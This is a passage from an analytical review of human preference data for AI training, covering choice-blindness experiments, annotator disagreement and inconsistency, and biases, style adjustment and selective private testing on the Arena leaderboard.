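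Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. The best version, which used the mouse but not the webcam, raised the quality of answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, according to an AI judge. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised it by 0.11. Only the predictions came with a level of confidence that the training method could use, so the difference does not show that mouse movements are better evidence than people's own answers.

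Predictions that are wrong more than a third of the time cannot replace labels, but they might help developers decide which pairs to show to a second annotator, if annotators have agreed to the recording.

### Justifying an answer they had rejected

To test whether people remember their choices, psychologists secretly swap the chosen item for the rejected one and ask people why they chose it. In the first such experiment, published in 2005, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

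*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference labels. Fifty crowd workers each judged 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's dataset. For each pair, they read a conversation and selected the better of two possible answers shown side by side. In half the trials, a new page then showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to write down their reasons.

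In four trials per person, the page showed the answer that the participant had rejected. It did not show the chosen answer or the labels A and B, so participants could notice the swap only if they remembered what they had chosen.

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's written reason clearly stated that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. That happened in 18 of 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps. Wu then used AI models to compare each written reason with both answers and identify which one it described, and checked the results by hand.

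| What the written reason referred to | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The answer shown after the swap | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

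In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" because of the statement about brightness.

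### Does an unnoticed swap mean the choice was arbitrary?

Wu draws the strong conclusion from these results that people construct a preference on the spot, and that the task's wording and layout influence it in ways they cannot detect. If so, many labels may be unstable. Wu separately tests how deliberately corrupted labels affect reward models.

But people can choose for good reasons and still miss a swap. Someone may pick the 9:10 train over the 9:40 because it leaves more time to change platforms, then fail to notice that the ticket is for the 9:40. That person forgot the time or trusted the ticket, but did not choose at random.

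Wu classified the reasons participants gave in the 182 undetected trials. In 69 of them, the reasons described the answer the participant had originally chosen. These participants may have noticed the swap and not reported it, or written from memory without reading the page closely. In either case, they remembered something about their choice. After the task, nine participants who had not reported any swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Only the 42 trials in which participants gave reasons specific to the swapped answer clearly show them adopting it.

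Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested directly whether people notice swaps without reporting them. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs and later had to explain their choice aloud. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers gave them a sheet with all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after unreported swaps.

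Many of those who had kept quiet about a swap said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. Nine of the ten who never reported a swap thought the mismatches were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of faces, participants later identified only 29% of the unreported swaps, so the share that people notice but don't report depends heavily on how memorable the items are. Nobody has run the same test with pairs of chatbot answers.

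Poor memory does not fully explain choice blindness either. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings changed by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers revealed that some ratings had been altered and asked for the original ones, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. Many had apparently accepted the altered rating while still remembering their own.

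Wu argues that silent detection makes no practical difference, which is true if the platform has recorded the wrong choice, because it would store the same corrupted label whether or not the annotator noticed. In this experiment, however, participants chose before the swap, so it did not affect their original labels. The result shows that annotators may fail to correct a recording error, but not how often their first choices are unreliable.

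Wu also reports that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which could reflect weak preferences or real differences in taste.

### What a retest would add

Wu leaves a retest of the original choices to future work. Researchers could show participants the same pairs again after two weeks, with both answers visible. If participants repeat their original choice on, for example, 75% of both the swapped and unswapped pairs, the swap had no lasting effect. If they repeat it on 75% of the unswapped pairs but only 50% of the swapped ones, the swap probably changed their preferences. If they repeat it on only 50% of both, their first choices were close to arbitrary.

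Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a similar test with faces. Their 32 participants chose the more attractive of two faces and typed reasons for half of their choices. They reported 17% of the swaps at the time. About six minutes later, they rated each face's attractiveness separately, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher these 25 rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected.

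| What happened after the choice | Gap after about six minutes | Gap after about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reasons for the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Reasons for the face they had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After a swap, participants still preferred their original choice on average, although by less than usual. Two weeks later, the effect of the swap had disappeared. The first choices were therefore not arbitrary, even though people had missed most of the swaps. Results may differ for chatbot answers, because comparing two texts takes more effort than comparing two faces.

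### Written reasons and what stays on the screen

Some labelling projects, including those of Wang and colleagues and Lv and colleagues, ask annotators to write down their reasons. A specific reason shows that the annotator has read at least part of an answer, and a reviewer can check it against the text. But the reason cannot confirm that the platform recorded the right choice. In Wu's experiment, when annotators didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, the reasons they wrote were about as long as reasons for real choices and took about as much time to write. Even a convincing reason may not be what led the annotator to choose that answer. A vague reason such as "Good response" verifies very little because it fits almost any answer.

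Writing reasons may also affect the preference itself. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, people who had explained the choice they actually made showed a larger gap in preference between the two faces a few minutes later than people who had not. Projects that use a strength scale should therefore ask how strong the preference is before asking for reasons.

There is a good case for keeping both answers visible while annotators write their reasons, with the chosen one clearly marked. Annotators could then notice a wrong click or a recording error without relying on memory. They could also give reasons that compare the two answers, such as "A lists the steps and B leaves out the last one", which a reviewer can check against both texts. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, so annotators there may notice more swaps. Researchers could test this by swapping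 the marked choice for two groups, one that sees both answers and one that sees only the supposed choice.

A button for correcting the choice might also help, since many of Grassi and colleagues' participants blamed themselves or the computer and so said nothing. The platform should store both the original choice and the correction, because some annotators will use the button after changing their minds.

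## Repeated labelling and audits of existing preference data

Some preference datasets contain several labels for the same pair, either from different people or from one person on different days, so researchers can look for disagreement without running a new experiment. Because the labels come from ordinary annotation work, they show how common disagreement is in practice, but they are weaker evidence about its causes than an experiment would be.

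### Why people disagree about the same pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, marking one answer as significantly or slightly better or declaring a tie. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, *Diverging Preferences* converted the five-point helpfulness ratings into preferences, counting a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant.

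A pair is diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one annotator had a significant preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

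| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
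| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described itself as a robust server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. In a style example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In a refusal example, a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and only one answer complied. In an error example, an answer to a number theory question recommended a method for finding prime numbers, which does not solve the problem.

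Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement came from unclear requests and style, and that it reflects individual preferences more than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because their scheme has no category for careless annotation. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the chatbots' answers. If an annotator had clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the researchers would still have recorded the difference in length as the cause.

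The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. When three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the full set of causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). They could test their explanations by coding pairs on which annotators agreed. If length differs just as often in those pairs, it does not explain why annotators disagree only on some pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that strong disagreements rarely carried over from one answer format to another, which is another reason for caution.

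Random mistakes can also produce many diverging pairs. Suppose all annotators prefer the same answer in each pair, but 10% of labels are slips. Four annotators would still split on 34% of pairs. However, kappa would then be about 0.64, and Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of only 0.27 for MultiPref. Slips alone would explain that figure only if they affected about a quarter of all labels, which would happen if annotators guessed on nearly half the pairs. Close pairs and real differences in taste therefore probably account for much of the disagreement, but measuring their share would require the same people to label the same pairs again.

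Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.22 points when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 points for pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. A chatbot trained with such a model would receive almost as much reward for an answer that pleases one side of a dispute as for one that everyone prefers. They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and these were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

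### A hundred labels for each pair

Four labels are a poor measure of how divided people are over a pair. If a pair splits the population evenly, four annotators will still all agree one time in eight. *Too Good to Be Real?*, the 2026 study that compared AI answers with real forum posts, largely avoided this problem by having 100 students judge all 400 of its pairs. The screen showed a question and two answers in random order, and hid vote counts and authors' names. Students chose which answer looked more human-written and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

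The students agreed on preferences much more than MultiPref's annotators did. The average kappa between two students ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, depending on how the AI had written its answers. If chance agreement was about 50%, two students made the same choice on 84% to 88% of the pairs of answers. Agreement would be about that high if 92% of students preferred the same answer in a typical pair.

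The pairs may have been easier to judge, since a chatbot's answer and a forum post usually differ more than two chatbots' answers do. The students all came from one university, so a broader group might have agreed less. The researchers acknowledge that asking both questions on the same page could also have influenced the students' choices.

A hundred labels per pair also do not make up for a small number of pairs. The 67.4% win rate of the AI's rewritten answers was measured on only 132 pairs and has a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 75%. Labels from more students would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions were sampled. For comparing two systems, it is therefore usually better to collect fewer labels on more pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Many labels per pair are more useful for studying disagreement.

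### Differences between groups and within them

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's backgrounds affect their judgements. 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that people would see some offensive ones. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness, rather than comparing answers.

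People who rated the same answer gave different scores in about 85% of cases, although this counts a 3 and a 4 as different. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they most likely describe odds, not points on the scale. The differences are therefore probably smaller than they sound. If half of the women rated an answer at least 4 for toxicity, an 18% reduction in the odds would mean that 45% of the men did so.

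People also disagreed a great deal within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both men and women, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Someone's gender or politics is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate a particular answer. Even so, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.

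Ali and colleagues also used the toxicity ratings to compare ways of handling disagreement. They trained seven models on each version of the data, and another AI model scored the results.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | 0.146 |
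| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information that developers should preserve. However, the versions also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave about 5,500 examples, while requiring full agreement left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. Averaging erases the record of who disagreed, yet worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from using the strength of everyone's rating, which an average partly retains.

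The researchers compared five-, three- and two-point scales and found that the five-point scale reduced toxicity most. Annotators used only the five-point scale, however. The researchers created the shorter scales afterwards by merging categories and, for the two-point version, discarding the neutral ratings. Their result shows that storing less detail than people gave led to a smaller reduction in toxicity, but it doesn't show how people would have answered with fewer options.

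### When one person gives different scores

Comparing different annotators' labels cannot show whether each annotator has a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. They looked for similar cases in PRISM's scores for chatbot replies and in PluriHarms, where people score from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request.

To find matching items, the researchers used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The minimum similarity for a match was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. The researchers called a person's two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly the standard deviation of such differences. By this rule, 136 of 683 candidate pairs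 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. Two different replies to the same question can deserve different scores. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, which probably has the same problem.

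The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent in meaning, but expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in each of the other four. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator rated the prompt they expected as more harmful by more than 15 points.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 29% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Even in these pairs, people may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. One reactor request scored 15 points higher on average than the other, so its wording may have sounded more dangerous.

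All these figures concern ratings, and a person's ratings can change while their choices stay the same. For example, someone might score answer A at 80 and answer B at 60 on Monday, then A at 60 and B at 40 on Thursday. Both ratings count as inconsistent, but the person prefers A on both days.

### What the inconsistent scores might mean

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. In one of the cases attributed to confusion or inattention, the chatbot only repeated the user's question, and the same person scored this reply 47 and 1.

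The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The 25 cases are 57% of the selected inconsistencies, not of all labels, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often people lack preferences in general. All 18 cases involving greetings or similar small talk fell into the "no preference" class. This gives little independent support for the classification, because the researchers considered the type of content when assigning the class.

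They then used a different measure of consistency to examine how inconsistency might affect verdicts about harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected for random sets of prompts that the same person had scored, so a lower ratio meant a more consistent annotator. People with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

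But careful judgement can also produce a high ratio. Suppose a theme contains five privacy questions, from harmless to very dangerous. Someone who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 varies far more within the theme than someone who gives all five a 95, although the first person may have read them more carefully. Filtering by this ratio could favour people who judge by topic, which might also explain why the "consistent" annotators found more prompts harmful.

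Filtering annotators by any criterion would change some verdicts. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, verdicts differed from those of the full pool for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators were included, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones were. Repeating the simulation with random halves of the annotators would show how many changes to expect by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

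Deliberately repeating items avoids many of these problems. The researchers recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, 500 repeats would add $250 to a project with 10,000 labels. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough for a reliable estimate, but this is optimistic for two-way choices. An annotator who makes the same choice 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeated pairs.

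### Choices that change within two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, planned their repeats in advance and used pairwise choices. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

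The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If everyone did so equally often, two answers from the same person would match about 89% of the time on the most stable pair and 68% on the least stable. The match rates may be lower for people in general, because 1,410 people started the study and those who kept returning were probably more conscientious.

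People changed their choices least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when each patient had several advantages. They also changed their choices more often if they took many features into account, and slightly more often if they took longer to decide. This suggests that much of the instability came from the difficulty of the choice rather than from accidental clicks.

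Some participants also seemed to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Over time, the steadier participants relied on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or become tired and stopped reading the rest. The choices look the same in both cases, but a developer would want to learn from the later ones if participants had worked out what mattered, and from the earlier ones if they had become tired.

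The changes also affected AI models trained on the choices. One type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable ones. For the less stable group, errors usually increased with the number of choices between the training data and the test data.

Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices, to learn which changes in their answers were thought through. Reasons would help, though people in choice-blindness experiments sometimes justified options they had rejected. Researchers could also show participants their conflicting answers side by side and ask which one they now endorse.

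### Error, missing instructions or real difference?

Suppose six annotators prefer one answer and four prefer the other. A developer can treat the four as mistaken, write clearer instructions so that more annotators agree, or keep both preferences. Researchers disagree about which of these options should be the default.

There is good evidence that some disagreement between annotators is error. When researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study disagreed, they settled most cases by discussion, apparently because one of them had often missed a detail. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging labels removes errors only when they don't lean in one direction, but the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were also more lenient about harm.

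Defenders of the error view can reply that a better statistical model could estimate each annotator's strictness and reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that such a model would still blur the distinction between annotators who have no opinion and those who are torn between two considerations. The distinction matters because a developer should discard a label from someone with no opinion, whereas a label from someone who is torn contains information about both considerations.

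Clearer instructions could settle many of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues found. For example, a rule that answers should be as brief as possible would settle the necklace pair. Such a rule may go against users' taste, but annotators without a written rule apply their own, and outsiders can criticise a written rule more easily. Instructions help less when annotators lack information about the user. Annotators can't learn from any guideline what the person who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" had in mind, so it would be better to ask that person to judge the answers.

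Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue for keeping both preferences when annotators disagree. By their account, language researchers first treated variation in labels as error, in tasks such as grammatical tagging that seemed to have one right answer. Later researchers used the variation to improve their models. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that it is also worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself), because it represents the variety of people's values. They want developers to choose annotators who reflect the intended users and to publish each person's labels. They would still remove misclicks and misunderstandings, though they admit that these are hard to tell apart from real differences.

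A critic can object that a model often has to give one answer. Xu, Santosh and Plank respond that judges also have to issue one binding ruling, but they publish dissenting opinions that later courts can use. This comparison works for a decision that comes with an explanation, but a user who wanted 53 words and got 356 gains nothing from a record that others agreed with them. The developer would have to use the dissent, for instance by training the model to ask how much detail the user wants. Dissent is also not worth preserving if the annotator had no preference, as with the greeting.

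### What the developer is asking annotators for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the right response to disagreement depends on the annotators' role. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

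| Role | Example of a question | Suitable annotators | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Treat it as error and correct it |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Usually look for one right answer |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | A representative sample | Record how many people hold each view |
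| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

The annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Comparing labels with the designers' own answers suits the first role. High agreement between annotators is a good sign when they are applying the designers' standard or judging a fact. But if the aim is to learn what a divided community thinks, high agreement may mean the developer recruited people who are too similar. Consistency over time matters in every role, because a choice an annotator would reverse the next day is weak evidence of anyone's views and a weak basis for authority.

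Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence role better, because its researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

Projects run into trouble when they give annotators incompatible roles. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards undermines that aim by dismissing annotators who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions can have a similar effect. InstructGPT's contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but some may have applied company policy, some their own views and some what they thought the public would say. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains low agreement.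 Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same pairs and telling each group to apply a different one of these standards.

One criticism of the extension role is that it gives a small group of designers power over how a widely used system behaves. Coyne points out in its defence that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, and that extension makes clear who is responsible for harm. In the evidence role, annotators' judgements about facts are only as good as their knowledge, and a confident majority can be wrong.

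Giving annotators authority to decide on the public's behalf addresses the worry about the designers' power, but the company still chooses the annotators, writes the question and can ignore the result. Coyne replies that a company could bind itself to the annotators' decisions, as governments do with independent bodies they create. If it does not, calling the annotators representatives of the public may shift blame to people who had no real control.

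One chatbot answer can contain a medication dose, a tone of voice and a political judgement, so an overall preference label mixes several roles. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with different annotators and different rules for combining their judgements. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same choice between the three roles.

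## Field evidence from public voting and paid annotation work

Most preference labels are collected outside experiments. Visitors to public voting sites judge answers to their own questions, and paid annotators work under time limits and pay rules that a short study can't reproduce. These settings provide millions of judgements from real users with real incentives. But voters are not randomly assigned to conditions and rarely judge the same pair twice, and outsiders know little about who they are. Field evidence can therefore show that a problem exists, but it rarely identifies the cause.

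### How Arena collects votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the largest source of public votes on AI answers. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also declare a tie or reject both answers, and LMArena told them not to feel pressured to vote if they were unsure. The ranking depends only on how models do against each other, so rejecting both answers can't give both models a low score.

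Voters know what they meant by their own questions, while paid annotators often have to guess what the asker meant. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, although some visitors try to identify a model by asking who made it. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena discards such conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. It also removes many copies of very common prompts, which account for about 10% of votes.

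Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted over 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper that introduced the site. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for text alone. Arena also sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

The top models' scores are close. In November 2026 the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527, seven points above the second. On the Elo scale, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of votes that aren't ties. The fifteenth model was 34 points behind the leader and would still win about 45% of such votes against it.

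On the text leaderboard, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on a pair. The nine million votes therefore contain almost no information about inter-annotator agreement or self-consistency, so researchers can't use them to tell differences in taste from wavering or carelessness.

### Biases that appeared when the interface changed

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats, in which the user talks to one model, into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that users' votes in these contests were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

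Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model, so that those extra wins are credited to the position or the company instead of the model's quality. The position term is easy to justify, since nobody has a good reason to prefer an answer for being on the left. The company term is more debatable. Someone who has been chatting with one company's model may have picked it because they like how that company's models write, so the advantage may partly reflect real taste. The advantage could also arise because the new answer matches the tone of the earlier conversation. Arena could separate these explanations by giving users an earlier conversation with a model they had not picked.

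The new contests also contain longer and harder requests than the old ones, and Arena uses only their votes for one side or the other. A change in a model's score after May 2026, when Arena began counting these votes, may therefore come from the new mix of questions and answer options.

### Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate the content of models' answers from their presentation (*Does style matter*, 2024). It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. By this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

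Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer, on the group's rescaled measure, beats an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. When the group left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

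The table shows how the adjustment changed the ranks of some models. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6, 6 | 4, 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

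Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell furthest. Claude 3 Opus rose, mainly because of the adjustment for formatting. On all prompts, it moved from 16th to 8th when the group adjusted only for headings, bold text and lists, but only to 14th when the group adjusted only for length.

The new ranks aren't necessarily correct. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, a model that works through a maths problem step by step writes longer answers and makes fewer mistakes, so the adjustment may attribute some of its wins to length and rank it too low. Controlled experiments on length and style give stronger evidence that such cues sway people, but they cannot determine the right correction for Arena's mix of questions.

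The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it went back to unadjusted scores for search while it studied the difference. It has also tested a version of the adjustment that includes emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival voting platform whose ranking also accounts for loading time, since people may prefer an answer because it appeared sooner.

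Some critics think no adjustment can make the votes reliable. Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters prefer impressive-looking answers to correct ones, and cites a winning answer that invented details about *The Wizard of Oz*. Experiments with planted mistakes have shown that voters do miss errors like this. But the 52% measures disagreement with Surge AI, not error. The company would benefit if developers paid for expert labels instead, and for some of the questions only the voter knew the best answer.

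### How two votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how far the top rank depends on individual votes. They used an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on the score gap between two models, removed them and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from when GPT-4 led the ranking, removing two votes swapped the first and second models.

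Both votes were unexpected losses for the second-placed model, against opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results change Bradley–Terry scores the most. If a model should beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, one loss lowers its score about nine times as much as one win raises it. A misclick in such a contest therefore affects the scores far more than one in a contest between two equal models.

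The two leaders were versions of the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, with almost equal scores, and Huang and colleagues searched for the two votes whose removal would most affect their order. Removing two votes at random would almost never change it. It would be more accurate to call such models tied than to call the whole ranking unreliable.

In MT-bench, a smaller dataset in which experts compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions, 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) had to be removed to change the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the experts and the questions. However, MT-bench covered only six models, and a ranking of a few models with wide gaps between them is harder to change regardless of who votes. Professional basketball rankings were also fragile, even though the winner of each game is not in doubt. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team came first.

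Careless votes can also change models' rankings, even when no one selects which votes to alter. In a case study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved models by up to five places. Researchers have shown that a few hundred deliberately dishonest votes can distort the ranking, and Arena now filters out users with abnormal voting patterns.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

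A developer can also move up the leaderboard without manipulating votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million contests between 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and published only the score of the model they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 models between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

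Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. But the strategy of picking the best of many scores works because of that noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 would score about 20 points too high.

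More votes shrink this advantage. In Arena's own simulation, it was about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and it fell towards zero as new votes arrived after the release. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's operators object that this simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that its result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The objection is fair, but even 11 points is more than the leader's margin in November 2026.

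Arena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues think developers instead find the model that suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best one for other purposes. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. An AI judge decided these wins, so Arena is right that the experiment doesn't measure gains in human votes.

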